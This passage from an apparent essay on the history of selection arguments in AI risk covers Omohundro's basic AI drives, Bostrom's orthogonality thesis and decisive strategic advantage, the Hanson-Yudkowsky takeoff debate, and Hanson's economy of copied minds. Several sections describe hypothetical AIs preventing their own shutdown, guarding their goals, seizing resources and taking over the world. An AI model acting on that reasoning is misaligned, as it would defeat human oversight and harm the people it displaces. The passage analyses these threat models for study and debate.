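A mutant that leaves twice as many offspring as its rivals (s = 1) has about an 86% chance of spreading its mutation through a large population, compared with 6% for a mutation with a 3% advantage.

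The comment gave Hanson's colonists as another example, since a type of coloniser that is very rare at the start can come to dominate the frontier without becoming more complex. Bostrom's hobbyists are a similar case. He feared that competition would remove art and leisure, and removing a trait takes far less selection than building one. Much of what the selection arguments predict likewise doesn't require new complex traits to evolve.

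The reply does not defeat the encryption proposal. If the limit on replication is part of the encrypted instructions, a mutation there should produce a device that doesn't work rather than one that replicates without limit. But another commenter doubted that makers would keep the encryption, since a device that must constantly decrypt its instructions and cannot adapt is at a disadvantage. Encryption could then have the same problem as Bostrom's tax on non-hobbyists, which handicaps any society that adopts it alone.

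### Deriving the danger from goals

While Yudkowsky was arguing that selection is weak outside biology, Omohundro was deriving selfish-looking behaviour without using selection. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro presented the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, in a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He began with any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and however the system was built, including by genetic algorithms.

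Such a system has reason to improve itself, because a faster algorithm will help with everything it does afterwards. But a careless change might permanently give it a different goal, so it also has reason to make its goals explicit in a utility function, which gives possible outcomes a numerical score, and to protect that function from changes. It has reason to prevent itself from being switched off, because it could then do nothing more to raise the score. It also has reason to acquire more matter, energy, space and time, because these would help with almost any goal, and the goal alone gives it no reason to avoid taking them from others.

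In Omohundro's account, an AI could become rational faster and more thoroughly by examining its own design than through natural selection. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever and be no better off. Competitors profit from such inconsistencies, so markets and natural selection tend to remove them. But Omohundro said these pressures act only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, while an AI examining its own design would look for every possible weakness.

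In *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), the research project Responsible Intelligent Systems objected that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the chess moves the program searches. More computing power would not make the program consider blocking the off switch, because that is not a chess move. This is correct for an ordinary chess program, but Omohundro had defined his systems as acting in the world, so his argument concerns a robot that can consider its own power supply.

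Bostrom generalised the argument in a 2012 paper, starting from a point close to Yudkowsky's. He reasoned that an intelligent alien would probably have evolved, so one could expect it to care about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake. Its only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. His orthogonality thesis holds that a mind's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. This is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom notes in a footnote that giving a machine a particular goal might still be very hard.

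Orthogonality alone would make a superintelligent machine unpredictable. Instrumental convergence restores some predictability, because even a machine that only wants to count grains of sand has reason to survive, keep its goal, improve its intelligence and technology, and gather resources. Modest goals offer little protection. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to recheck the count, as long as each check slightly raised its confidence and it had no better use for the resources.

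Bostrom was more cautious than Omohundro about the pressure towards rationality. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and correcting them all takes effort. He also warned that competition complicates the reasons for gathering resources "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". For instance, a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Both qualifications make an agent's behaviour depend on its rivals, so predicting that behaviour from its goals alone is least reliable in a world of many competing AIs.

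Omohundro's conclusion is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that designed minds lack selfish instincts, because an instrumental reason to survive applies only when survival serves some other goal. A chess robot has no reason to resist being switched off if an exact duplicate will go on playing in its place, whereas an evolved fear of death would persist even then. Bostrom observed that software agents may care little about preserving any particular copy.

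By 2012, someone who wanted to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous needed to assume only a capable agent with a badly chosen goal. This did not refute the selection argument, but it gave people who worried about AI one less reason to make it. They could leave out the premises that Yudkowsky had shown were hard to satisfy.

### How many of the conditions AI models meet

Yudkowsky wrote his conditions with firms and nanodevices in mind. AI models meet most of them, but largely at different levels, some among identical copies of a model and others across successive models.

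| Condition | Copies of one model | Successive models |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Yes, people copy the file | Loosely, developers reuse data, code and methods |
| Varied characteristics | Almost none | Yes |
| Varied reproduction | Yes, but not because of differences between copies | Yes, a few models get most of the use |
| Lasting correlation between the two | No | In part, since price and marketing also matter |
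| Faithful inheritance | Nearly perfect | Uneven |
| Frequent births | Yes | Yes, often within months |
| Many iterations | Yes | Not yet |

Copies of a single model resemble the encrypted nanodevices. Each copy inherits the whole model, so copies differ little except in their instructions and stored memories. Successive models are more like firms. They differ a great deal, and developers train many of them largely from scratch, so a successor may lack a quirk that made its predecessor popular, though it may still acquire the quirk if developers train it on the predecessor's output.

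Inheritance and variation occur together when people download a model, train it further and share the result for others to alter in turn. Most of the numbers that make up the model are passed on almost unchanged, but the variants still differ. Boudry and Friederich liken the process to domestication because people still decide which variants to copy.

The shortage of generations is the most serious obstacle to cumulative selection. At two generations a year, 768 generations would take 384 years, so selection among models is unlikely to build a complicated survival instinct from small accidental changes any time soon. But training already produces complicated behaviour, and selection only has to spread it, much as bankruptcy selects among business plans that people have already written. If one model in a thousand has some trait, and models with it leave twice as many successors as the rest,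 half of all models will have it after ten generations, or five years at the same rate.

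## How a fast takeoff would leave no population to select from

People who expected a fast takeoff did not think selection among AI models would have even five years to work. They forecast that one AI would get so far ahead of the others that competition would end almost as soon as it mattered. There would then be no population to select from, however well AI models met Yudkowsky's six conditions.

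### How one AI could end the competition

The AI in this forecast becomes good enough at AI research to improve its own design, and each improvement helps it find the next. Its lead over other projects grows until it can stop them from catching up. It also keeps its goals from changing, in itself and in any copies it makes.

Bostrom put the self-improvement into a formula in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which an online reading group summarised in *Superintelligence 6*:

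Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given gain in intelligence takes. If both stay constant, intelligence rises linearly. If the system does the work itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, growth becomes exponential. If recalcitrance also falls, growth is faster than exponential. But if recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and growth is linear again.

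The formula therefore gives no forecast until someone supplies a value for recalcitrance. Bostrom distinguished slow takeoffs (decades or centuries), moderate ones (months or years) and fast ones (minutes to days). He thought recalcitrance might be low partly because a human-level AI could use spare hardware and read most of the internet. Readers of *Superintelligence 6* objected that a project would probably have used up these resources before its AI reached human level. One of them also questioned what the formula measures, asking whether a computer twice as powerful as another is twice as smart because it calculates twice as many square roots, or only a little smarter because it can predict the weather a few days further ahead.

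The value of a lead depends heavily on the speed of growth. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both follow the same path:

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 26 | About 67 million times |
| Two weeks | 13 | About 8,000 times |
| Month | 6 | 64 times |
| Year | 0.5 | About 1.4 times |

A six-month gap is realistic. Katja Grace wrote in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later post for the reading group she ran, that leading projects in the historical cases Bostrom considered were a few months to a few years ahead. Bostrom called a lead big enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage.

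In a dissent he contributed to Grace's post, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thought such a jump unlikely. Ten thousand is a little over 13 doublings, so by his standard a six-month lead is decisive only if capability doubles about every two weeks or faster. Another reader, Diego Caleiro, thought the standard too strict because a project could steal wealth or concentrate on defeating the world's armies. Christiano replied that governments were more likely to confiscate a successful firm's assets than the firm was to get away with robbing everyone else.

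Even an enormous lead might be temporary. In the weekly case, the rival reaches the leader's present level six months later. If the leader has hit a physical limit by then, the rival can catch up, so the leader has to act while it is still ahead. Yudkowsky expected an AI without human-like morals to act. In a 2008 blog debate, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he illustrated the choice with made-up payoffs of 10 for sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe.

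Human groups have sometimes held back from seizing power, as when the United States did not use its brief monopoly on atomic bombs to conquer the world. Grace's readers disagreed about whether it could have, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its army and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. One of them suggested that a government would refuse a gamble with equal chances of ruling the world and being destroyed, while an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. Bostrom also thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive advantage to form a singleton.

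Goal protection matters because a singleton could consist of a billion copies of one AI, which is still a population. If copying sometimes altered the AI's goals, and copies that wanted more computers multiplied faster, selection would start again inside the singleton. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most goals should be stable. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. But to keep its goals, an AI has to predict correctly what each change to its code will do, perhaps through a million changes in a row. Yudkowsky expected a carelessly built AI to drift at first, then make its values permanent once it could guarantee the results of its own changes.

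A fast takeoff would end selection only if the growth stayed inside one project, and the 2008 debate was mainly about whether that would happen. If thousands of rival AIs improved together, with a new generation at each weekly doubling, they would go through 52 generations in a year, and selection could act at each one.

### Whether progress stays in one place

Hanson's test case in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson could think of nobody who had come closer to running a self-improving project, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come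 from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson gave a similar explanation for larger changes in history. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry left much more room for latecomers, mainly because knowledge leaked to them. He expected AI to resemble farming and industry, with many owners and suppliers sharing the gains.

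Yudkowsky thought AIs would find it hard to share what they learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each builds new ideas around it, their thoughts are effectively in different languages, even if they started with the same code. Improvements to one program's code would be of little use to a program with a different design. If AI projects remained as different as they were in 2008, he concluded, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread."

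Yudkowsky's argument that AIs could not easily share improvements depended on the AI of the time, as he acknowledged. He said his opponents had to show that this would change, and to some extent it has. Developers can now train one model on the output of another, which passes on skills without anyone translating the first model's internal concepts. But Yudkowsky's second argument does not require a single winner. Even if AIs traded every improvement with one another, human brains could not adopt any of them, and people would be like a country that no one can invest in. That outcome would be bad for people and would also leave a large population of competing AIs.

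Near the end of the debate, Hanson said he found it incredible that an AI could go from unimportant to able to take over the world in roughly a week. He estimated that this would take about sixty doublings, or one every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky answered that it might take years to bring the AI to the critical point, and that even a two-year takeoff after that would be enough for his argument.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Sixty doublings in two years is one every 12 days, so a six-month lead would amount to 15 doublings, or a factor of about 33,000, which is more than Christiano's 10,000. But a one-month lead would give a factor of less than six, and a slower takeoff gives everyone else more time to react. Hanson noted that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult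 but "hardly unheard-of".

James Miller, an economist who wrote a guest post for the debate, suggested that Hanson was describing the time after the first copied human minds, and Yudkowsky the time around an intelligence explosion. If a long gap separated the two periods, both men could be right, and selection could act throughout the gap.

### What competition would make AIs want

In *Evolved Desires* (Hanson, 2008), one of his posts in the debate, he divided possible futures into those with a singleton and those with competing powers. He argued that the competitive futures are easier to analyse because we can use selection to predict what the creatures in them will want. For instance, he expected them to care about the success of their whole lineage, and so to fear a global catastrophe far more than a car accident that kills one member.

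Carl Shulman, another contributor, had argued that evolved creatures would be willing to gamble for very high stakes. He thought a lineage would value a 1% chance of winning the whole solar system as highly as a guaranteed 1% share. Hanson replied that selection favours caution about risks that affect a whole lineage at once, because gains and losses multiply over time.

A commenter on the post gave an example in which each creature of a cautious type leaves 100 offspring per period. Each creature of a gambling type is equally likely to leave 1 or 1,000, and all gamblers alive in the same period get the same result. The gamblers average 500.5 offspring, about five times as many as the cautious type. But after ten periods, five lucky and five unlucky, a gambler has 10¹⁵ descendants and a cautious creature has 10²⁰. For a gambler to have more descendants, at least seven of the ten periods must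 be lucky. The chance of that is about 17%, and it shrinks towards zero over longer spans.

Hanson inferred that selection favours creatures with logarithmic preferences, for whom each doubling of their resources is worth the same amount. Yudkowsky accepted that evolved creatures would act this way when they faced a long series of gambles, but denied that this revealed what they would ultimately want. An AI that wanted as many copies as possible would also play safe, because that is the best policy over a long series. The two kinds of AI would behave alike and leave the same number of copies, so selection would not favour either. Shulman added that an AI with foresight could change its policy as soon as conditions changed, without waiting for mutation and selection.

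So selection can be a more reliable guide to what AIs will do than to what they ultimately want. The difference matters if the situation changes. In a final conflict, with no more gambles to come, an AI that wanted copies of itself might take a risk that an AI with logarithmic preferences would refuse.

Four days later, Hanson posted "Two Visions of Heritage", in which his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about values more than mathematics. Hanson saw the human inheritance as a mass of innovations in cells, minds, farms and factories, most of them produced by competition. These innovations carry values as well as knowledge, and he expected those values to keep changing. In Yudkowsky's vision, as Hanson understood it, a small team instead builds an AI that takes over the world and forever "loves what that genius team wants it to love".

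Yudkowsky said this did not represent his views "even poorly". He wanted a Friendly AI to take its aims from what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than from its programmers' own values. Hanson answered that this was still Yudkowsky's choice of values, and that many people would see an attempt to impose it as an act of war.

Yudkowsky also asked what good things Hanson's future would contain if almost nobody in it valued those things for themselves. If the answer was "nothing", he wrote, people should take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson replied that he was describing the universe as it is, rather than as he wanted it to be. He gave one example of a changed value, that copied minds would be only mildly upset by death when recent copies survive, and said it did not seem terrible to him. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's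 question, which is close to the one Bostrom had raised in 2004.

Yudkowsky drew a darker conclusion from the selection argument than Hanson did. In "Singletons Rule OK", he called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent" and cited Hanson's own work on the race to the frontier as a reason. He expected competing powers to waste huge resources on attack and defence, while most of their descendants became little more than replicators. If AIs improved too slowly for one to take over, he wanted copied human minds to set up a central authority under majority control. He expected evolution to shape the future if nobody took charge, though he did not expect it to shape the first powerful AI.

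### How far selection arguments lost ground

Writers on AI risk still discussed selection in these years, but only briefly. Yudkowsky and colleagues focused their short 2010 overview for the Singularity Institute on a sudden intelligence explosion, though they cited Bostrom's 2004 essay three times. They warned that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would prefer reproducing to supporting humans. They also called for research on preventing dangerous evolutionary dynamics among copied minds, and noted that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win an arms race. But they treated selection mainly as one more way for a single AI to acquire bad goals before an intelligence explosion.

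*Superintelligence* similarly gives one of its fifteen chapters, about a tenth of the text, to multipolar scenarios. About four pages of that chapter discuss whether evolution leads to good outcomes, and the last ten or so consider how a singleton might form after all. Readers took the single-agent argument to be the main one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* rebuilt the book's case as a list of premises, the second of which was that some superintelligent agent would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

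Caleiro reminded the 2014 reading group that Bostrom had first proposed a singleton as a way of stopping evolutionary pressures, which might take much less power than ruling the world. Christiano replied that he completely disagreed with the picture of the future behind this, and that a singleton with such limited powers would not be very important. His reply shows that doubting a fast takeoff did not automatically lead people back to selection arguments. Grace observed in the same discussion that few people believed a single AI project would get to dictate the future. Most of the sceptics, however, were not making Bostrom's 2004 argument.

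Nobody in these exchanges refuted the selection argument. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay had argued only that selection is limited in its ability to build complex traits, and he and Bostrom both looked to a singleton to prevent the outcome they feared. For anyone who expected a singleton soon, its goals were a more urgent problem than long-run competition. This priority made sense if progress stayed local and goals stayed fixed. If either assumption failed, the original danger would return, and few people had been studying it.

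Hanson had complained about this emphasis in 2008. He approved of Yudkowsky's working on the problem of a single powerful AI, but feared that overestimating its likelihood would draw too much attention away from other important scenarios. The emphasis lasted well beyond 2014. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, written when forecasts of human-level AI had shortened to between two and five years, found that most plausible scenarios still leaned heavily towards one dominant project or AI.

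Around 2004, the selection literature consisted mainly of a few papers by Hanson and Bostrom and some mailing-list arguments. It stayed small while the literature on a single superintelligence grew, so "decline" is still too strong a word if it suggests that people abandoned a flourishing field. Bostrom was still writing about evolution in 2009, and Sotala took up the argument in 2012. Hanson kept at it longest, and in *On Evolved Values* (Hanson, 2021) he again predicted that our descendants, biological or artificial, would come to value having more descendants if their environments allowed enough selection.

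In January 2015, soon after *Superintelligence* came out, the research group AI Impacts held a workshop with Hanson on multipolar scenarios, in which AIs compete with one another. The workshop produced a list of possible projects on how such scenarios might arise, what would happen in them and how to make them safe. Hanson was by then well into writing a book about what would happen if the competitors were copies of human minds.

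## Hanson's economy of copied minds and the dispute over its value

Hanson had sketched the idea for his book more than twenty years earlier in *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), where he asked what would happen if engineers learned to copy brains before they learned to design minds. They would need to know how each small part of a brain responds to its neighbours, and how the parts of one particular brain connect. They could then run a model of that brain on a computer without understanding how it thinks, much as a programmer can move old software to a new machine without knowing how it works. At the time, Hanson called such a copy an upload rather than an em.

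*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) described the economy that copied minds, or "ems", would create, down to details such as cooling pipes and swearing. Nobody else worked out a selection scenario in so much detail during the years when most attention went to a single superintelligence.

### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

A company that wants a thousand programmers today has to find a thousand people. With ems, it could run a thousand copies of one excellent programmer if it had enough computers. The copies would start with all her skills, so nobody would have to raise or train them, and the supply of workers could grow as fast as factories could build computers.

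Hanson's 1994 example is an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. She will agree to be copied if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wage covers a minimum standard. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can start life in debt for its own hardware. She therefore keeps agreeing until the wage falls to her minimum. Even if most other lawyers refuse to be copied, that won't protect their pay, because a few willing ems can fill the whole market.

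Suppose 10,000 lawyers earn $100,000 a year each, running an em costs $100 a year, and the wage halves whenever the number of lawyers doubles. If one em will work for $200 a year, copies of her will keep entering the trade until five million lawyers earn $200 each. No human lawyer could live on that. If a second, equally skilled em will accept $150, his copies will keep entering until about 6.7 million lawyers earn $150 each, and the first em's copies will leave. The trade then consists of lawyers who accept very low wages, although nobody set out to produce them.

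Growth doesn't bring the old wage back, because if demand for contracts rises tenfold, so does the number of copies, and the wage returns to $150. Hanson thought only strong global limits on copying could prevent this, and that enforcing them would require checking what everyone's computers were running.

These figures are invented, but they end up near Hanson's forecast. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 people have been scanned to make competing ems and engineers have found about 1,000 useful "tweaks", or small adjustments to an emulated brain. Such wages would be poor by modern standards, but Hanson points out that almost all animals, and most humans before the industrial era, lived near subsistence. Ems would at least be spared hunger and disease, and could have beautiful virtual surroundings at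 very little cost.

His main estimates are:

| Quantity | Hanson's estimate |
|---|---|
| People whose copies do most of the work | A few hundred to 1,000 |
| Typical speed of thought | 1,000 times human speed |
| Time for the economy to double | A few weeks to a month, against about 15 years now |
| Length of the em era | One or two calendar years |

The speed is a compromise. Hanson, in a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, explained that very fast ems have to live close together, because signals from distant colleagues seem to arrive late. Very slow ems would see their jobs change before their careers ended. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar month feels like about 83 years, so a typical em would see its economy change more slowly than people see theirs change today.

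Hanson based his growth estimate on factories, which can already make machines quickly but have limited use for extra machines without extra workers. He estimated that machine shops could produce their own mass in machines in one to three months, so an economy that also manufactured its workers might double about as fast. If it doubled every month for two years, it would become nearly 17 million times larger.

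### What competition selects

Hanson's copied minds, or ems, would meet the conditions for selection much better than the firms Yudkowsky considered, because a copy inherits everything in the original's mind. Hanson argued ten years before Bostrom's essay on evolution that copying would let values evolve fast enough to keep up with a changing world.

Much of this selection would happen before any long period of evolution, when employers and investors chose whom to copy. Picking 1,000 people out of eight billion selects one in eight million, or about 23 bits of selection by the measure Yudkowsky used for bankruptcies. No new trait has to evolve, because someone unusually willing to work may already exist. Hanson expects the typical em to be as exceptional as an Olympic champion or a head of state. He also makes weaker predictions from traits that correlate with productivity today, such as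 that ems would tend to be conscientious and married, and more religious than people now.

Selection would also act on attitudes to death. Hanson expects "spurs" to do most em work. These are copies that begin a working day rested and end or retire when the job is done. Using them would cut costs by a factor of two or three. A spur might think it was about to die, or it might compare its end to forgetting a party after drinking too much. Hanson predicts that ems will take the second view because those who hold it will get more work. He doesn't argue that it is philosophically correct.

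Hanson expected selection among ems to favour whatever brought a lineage the highest long-term return, including investment in skills and any leisure that paid for itself, and to eliminate other "frills". Ems that copied themselves for the pleasure of having copies would multiply for a while and then run short of money, while those too reluctant to copy would lose market share.

All the copies of one person form a clan, and clans would compete with one another, just as individuals would. Lenders might refuse credit to a copy if another member of its clan had deliberately defaulted, so a clan that controlled its members well could get cheaper loans and make more copies. Hanson expects clans to negotiate wages, share legal liability and act together in politics.

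Hanson also thinks ems would stay recognisably human. An engineer could copy, erase or pause an em, or change its speed, but could not combine one person's musical ability with another's memories. Tweaks might reduce an em's interest in art, sex or parenting, but he doubts they would remove any major human ability, because he thinks the brain is too complex for anyone to rearrange usefully. The em era and his forecast both end once people can redesign minds or build artificial ones that compete on cost.

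The economist Bryan Caplan argued on Econlib (2016) that Hanson had not taken selection far enough. Employers choosing so few people from the whole human race could pick the most robot-like, he wrote, which would leave little of the human detail in Hanson's book. The objection has some force if 23 bits of selection are available for obedience. But employers also need skill and initiative, and each extra requirement leaves fewer candidates from whom to choose the most docile.

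### Copies that share a goal

Shulman, who had also taken part in the 2008 debate, thought competition among ems could produce superorganisms, which would be much more tightly knit than clans. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) defines a superorganism as a group of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Such a group could save a worker's mind at its freshest moment, load a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards, whereas ems that cared mainly about themselves would try to escape deletion. Shulman thought using fresh copies might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour, because no copy would work while tired or bored. A superorganism could also test training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best result as the template for the next generation and delete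 the rest.

At subsistence wages, a lineage of ems with even a small advantage could displace the rest. Suppose an ordinary em earns $100 a year and pays $100 for its hardware. A lineage whose ems each earn $110 on the same hardware can afford more copies, and it will keep making them until it has bid the price of hardware up to $110. Ordinary ems, still earning $100, can then no longer pay to run.

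Shulman expected countries to face the same pressure. A country that banned superorganisms might fall behind one that allowed them, and this could happen very fast in an economy that doubled every few weeks. He also imagined a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. Self-interested ems would each face a 90% chance of death, whereas a superorganism could accept the loss and replace its members on captured hardware.

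The copies' shared goals would normally diverge as the copies had different experiences. A superorganism could prevent this by regularly replacing each copy with a fresh one from the same saved state. With so little variation, selection within the group would almost stop, but selection between groups would continue.

Shulman also described how groups might end that competition. Two rival countries that wanted to ban a dangerous technology could set up joint inspection teams made up of copies from each side's superorganism. Each country could admit the inspectors without fearing espionage, because they could send out only short, public messages and would regularly return to their saved states, forgetting what they had seen. Any inspector who found a violation could alert the world. More countries could join until the arrangement amounted to a singleton.

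On this account, selection could produce groups able to stop it. Shulman thought they would have good reason to stop it, because competition would push each group into risky experiments on its own minds. But their values might already have become inhuman by the time they succeeded, and someone could use the same methods to staff a permanent dictatorship with perfectly loyal police. He therefore recommended choosing and testing the first ems very carefully.

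Hanson was not convinced, and in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observed that the cells of one body or the members of one team share goals much more closely than whole species or nations do, which suggests that keeping values aligned is difficult on a large scale. Copies that keep reverting to one template also lose what they have learned, and a template suited to the average task may be worse than a specialist at each particular task. Hanson thought property rights and contracts could achieve most of the same gains. For instance, an em could agree before copying that a copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

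Hanson's historical evidence is weaker than it looks, because no species or nation has ever been able to restore its members to an earlier state of mind. His point about learning is stronger, at least for most jobs. But inspectors and police need loyalty more than new ideas, so Shulman's route to a singleton could work even if superorganisms never took over the labour market, though the states would still have to agree to it.

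### Would efficient work be worth living for?

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a section of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked how workers would feel in an economy much like Hanson's. Most people in worldwide surveys say they are quite happy or very happy, and the average score is 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Bostrom thought these surveys were of little use for predicting how ems would feel, because the ems' owners could adjust their moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. Owners competing for profit would choose whichever mood produced the most work.

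Nobody knows which mood would make copied minds the most productive workers. Bostrom wrote that if it is joyful eagerness, life in the em economy could be close to paradise. But cheerfulness may have spread among humans because it showed the neighbours that a person was healthy and well regarded, and employers might get more from workers who anxiously concentrate on avoiding mistakes. He imagined a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break, 49 years away, will also be her death. He did not forecast this outcome, but he could not rule it out.

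Competition might also replace pleasure and pain with a more efficient way of motivating a machine. Bostrom again worried that competition might eliminate consciousness altogether. He thought this more likely for AI designed from scratch, but ems could also lose consciousness through repeated modifications. The result might be what he called "a Disneyland with no children", a society of technological wonders with nobody to benefit from them.

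The psychiatrist Scott Alexander took up that phrase in "Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland" (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He was sure that intense competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, "necessarily" removes everything that is not as productive as possible, including love, family and art. Later that month, he wrote about his fear of competition more broadly in "Meditations on Moloch".

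Alexander did see one faint hope. If every agent in such an economy were completely predictable, the economy might work like a new set of physical laws. Patterns of trade might then start to copy themselves and evolve, and perhaps become conscious, without any of the traders noticing. Alexander called this part of the essay "total crackpottery", and even if it happened, it would not help the people or ems who had already disappeared.

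Alexander's main argument is close to Bostrom's 2004 argument about hobbies, but the ability to edit minds makes it stronger. An employer who wants a lawyer's skill but can't edit her mind also has to take her love of music. Even with editing, the word "necessarily" is justified only if love and art can be removed without reducing output, which Alexander's essay assumes without arguing for it.

Alexander gave more of an argument in his review of Hanson's book, Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He noted that some antidepressants already suppress sexual desire and that stimulants already help people concentrate. Ems have no bodies to damage, so their owners could use much stronger versions, try them on thousands of copies and reload any mind that broke. An employer might also control the reward centres of its workers' brains. Alexander expected ems to become "effectively inhuman", interested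 only in the task in front of them.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrated how useful ordinary human traits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain does not seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind may notice a problem that a focused one misses, and love and friendship help people work together. These traits evolved because they helped human ancestors compete, so Hanson expected employers to adapt them for new purposes before discarding them. He thought employers in an em economy would want many largely unaltered copies of Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding medical job.

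Today's brains need breaks, which is a good reason to doubt that the first owners of ems would strip their workers of human traits at once. But an edited brain might not need them. One reader of Hanson's reply pointed out that an em that did the same work with 10% less computing power could take over an industry, so research into such changes would be extremely profitable. Hanson offered no long-term assurances. He and Alexander could both be right if the human design survived the early em era and disappeared later.

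Hanson and Alexander would still disagree about whether the early era was good. Hanson argued that people already admire workaholics, and that most ems would find their lives worth living. He asked readers to look at the em world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it. Alexander granted that a world of happy people working eighteen hours a day is hard to fault if only happiness counts. But he replied that *Brave New World* also has full employment and plenty of food, and that he would defend his own values even if they were provincial and arbitrary.

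Hanson makes a reasonable case that a life of hard work can be a good one, but ems' own testimony would be weak evidence for it. Investors would have picked them partly for their willingness to go on living when life is hard, so ems would probably say life was worth living whether or not it was pleasant. Their memories could also mislead them. Hanson describes an em plumber who remembers twenty years of leisure, with only two hours of work a day. In fact, a thousand copies of him did a two-hour job every day, and only one of them continued to the next day, so the plumbers spent more than 99% of their time working.

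### What carries over to AI that copies nobody

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before human-level AI. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had moved toward human ability in the past twenty years, and they typically said 5% to 10% of the way. At a constant pace, that puts human-level AI two to four centuries away. Alexander objected that engineers usually build a machine long before they understand its biological equivalent. He noted that the first aeroplane did not flap its wings, and that emulation researchers were still struggling with a worm with only a few neurons. Alexander was right about the order, since AI systems were doing a great deal of skilled work before anyone could emulate a human brain.

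The argument about wages still holds despite this mistake, because it requires only that factories can produce workers cheaply. In his talk, Hanson applied it to any robot that can do what people do. Shulman also described superorganisms more generally in a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, where the competitors could be any intelligent programs that are cheap to copy. The copies of one AI model already resemble a clan in their shared origin, but they are not necessarily loyal to one another.

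Humans would also be in a similar position. In Hanson's scenario, people can no longer earn wages, but they start out owning the capital, so those with investments get rich as the economy grows. People who own little besides their ability to work would starve unless they had insurance or someone shared with them. Workers today don't rob pensioners because both groups depend on the same laws, and Hanson hoped ems would leave human property alone for the same reason. AI systems might have less reason to leave it alone if they did not rely on those laws to protect anything of their own.

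Hanson's forecasts about character depend much more on emulation. He could predict that ems would be married or religious because he knew which traits go together in humans. The first scans would probably destroy the brain, so early ems would have to be volunteers who expected decent treatment. Developers can copy an AI model without its consent and without paying it a wage it considers worth living for. The contract lawyer's minimum wage therefore no longer applies, and neither does the pressure that favours minds content with little. What spreads depends instead on what developers and their customers choose to copy.

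Hanson's reply to Alexander relied on the difficulty of redesigning a brain, which does not apply to AI models either. AI developers can change a model's design and training with each new version. This makes it easier for them to drop a trait that uses computing time and earns nothing, but they can also add traits that people want, as long as someone will pay for them.

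## Those who welcome machine selection, from Nick Land to effective accelerationism

Hanson expected copied minds to find life worth living. The philosopher Nick Land welcomed competition among machines without offering people any such reassurance. He taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which, according to Spike Art Magazine, mixed philosophy with jungle music, the occult and, later, heavy amphetamine use. Land did not intend a warning when he wrote in *Meltdown*, a short text from those years, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

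Land blends philosophy, cybernetics and science fiction, often in one sentence, and he rarely sets out an argument in steps. Put plainly, his position has four premises:

1. Profits pay for machines, and the machines earn profits that pay for better ones.
2. The markets and machines in this loop form a kind of intelligence.
3. Competition makes the loop more intelligent and less dependent on people.
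4. No goal outranks the growth of intelligence.

### Capitalism as a growing intelligence

Land describes the loop in "Teleoplexy", his essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#* (2014). He starts from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk's account of saving. A fisherman who spends a week making a net goes hungry that week and catches more fish afterwards. Once people use better tools to make still better ones, growth feeds on itself. Land compares this to an explosion. He concedes that explosions are dangerous and seldom last, so he expects modern governments to spend most of their effort controlling this one. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, an article on Land's idea of capital, grants that Land follows real tendencies in capitalism, but it criticises his belief that they lead to a technological singularity, citing the climate crisis against it.

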